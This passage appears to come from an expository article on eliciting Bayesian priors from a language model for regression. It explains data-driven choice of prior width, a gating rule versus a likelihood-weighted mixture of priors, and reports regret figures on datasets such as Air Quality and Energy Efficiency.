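Nobody can compute n* in practice, because δ depends on the true coefficient. But the data contain some evidence about it. Zou and Liu keep the language model's means, discard its standard deviations, and choose the width τ² that makes the observed data most probable. For uncorrelated features this gives

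τ² = (average squared gap between the data's estimates and the prior means) − σ²/n

or zero if the result is negative. The subtracted term is the gap that noise alone would produce. With σ² = 1 and n = 20, noise accounts for 0.05. If the average squared gap is also 0.05, τ² is zero and the estimates equal the prior means. If the gap is 0.41, τ² is 0.36, and the final estimates give the data a weight of 88% and the prior 12%.

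Zou and Liu tested this on a problem with random coefficients, which no language model could have guessed. With 20 examples, the original prior raised the log loss by 0.095 compared with a zero-centred prior. Choosing the width from the data reduced this increase to 0.023. Where the language model's means were good, choosing the width from the data made prediction errors 0.5–2.5% higher than using the model's own widths.

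#### A hard gate or a weighted mixture

Another approach is to decide whether to use the elicited prior at all. Zou and Liu's gate first estimates the coefficients from the data with a zero-centred prior. It accepts the elicited prior if that prior's means are at least as close to these estimates as zero is. Otherwise, it keeps the zero-centred prior.

A mixture can instead use both priors, weighting each by how well it predicted the data. If the priors start with equal weight and the data are three times as probable under the elicited prior as under the other, the elicited prior receives a weight of 0.75.

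To compare the two, Zou and Liu measured regret, which is how much the error exceeded that of the best available option. The table shows three of the external problems with 20 examples. The second column gives the change in error from using the elicited prior instead of the zero-centred prior that the gate falls back on.

| Dataset | Effect of the elicited prior | Gate's regret | Mixture's regret |
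|---|---|---|---|
| Air Quality | +9.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| BNG-pharynx | −12.6% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| Energy Efficiency | −7.4% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The gate accepted a harmful prior every time on Air Quality and nearly always rejected a helpful one on BNG-pharynx, the two datasets where its regret was highest. Two features almost determine the outcome in Air Quality, so the estimated coefficients are large, and even a poor guess is closer to them than zero is. The mixture's regret never exceeded 7.5%, although the gate did better than the mixture on Energy Efficiency, where accepting the prior outright was the best choice.

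The mixture is safer because it does not require an all-or-nothing choice on weak evidence, but for the same reason it reacts slowly. On the problem with random coefficients, it still gave the useless prior a weight of about 0.54, although the harm fell to 0.010.

The same idea could make an INP's predictions less vulnerable to errors in how it interprets a statement. Because of masking, one can run the network with and without the statement, then weight the two predictions by how well each version predicted the context data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not try this, and it could not help with zero-shot predictions, where spurious correlations did the most harm.

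Testing a prior against data also cannot reveal a mistake that the data share. If every steep curve in the available data oscillates quickly, the data will support a prior that links steepness to fast oscillation. Zou and Liu warn of a similar problem with house prices and health, where a language model's priors may reflect historical discrimination that is also present in the data.
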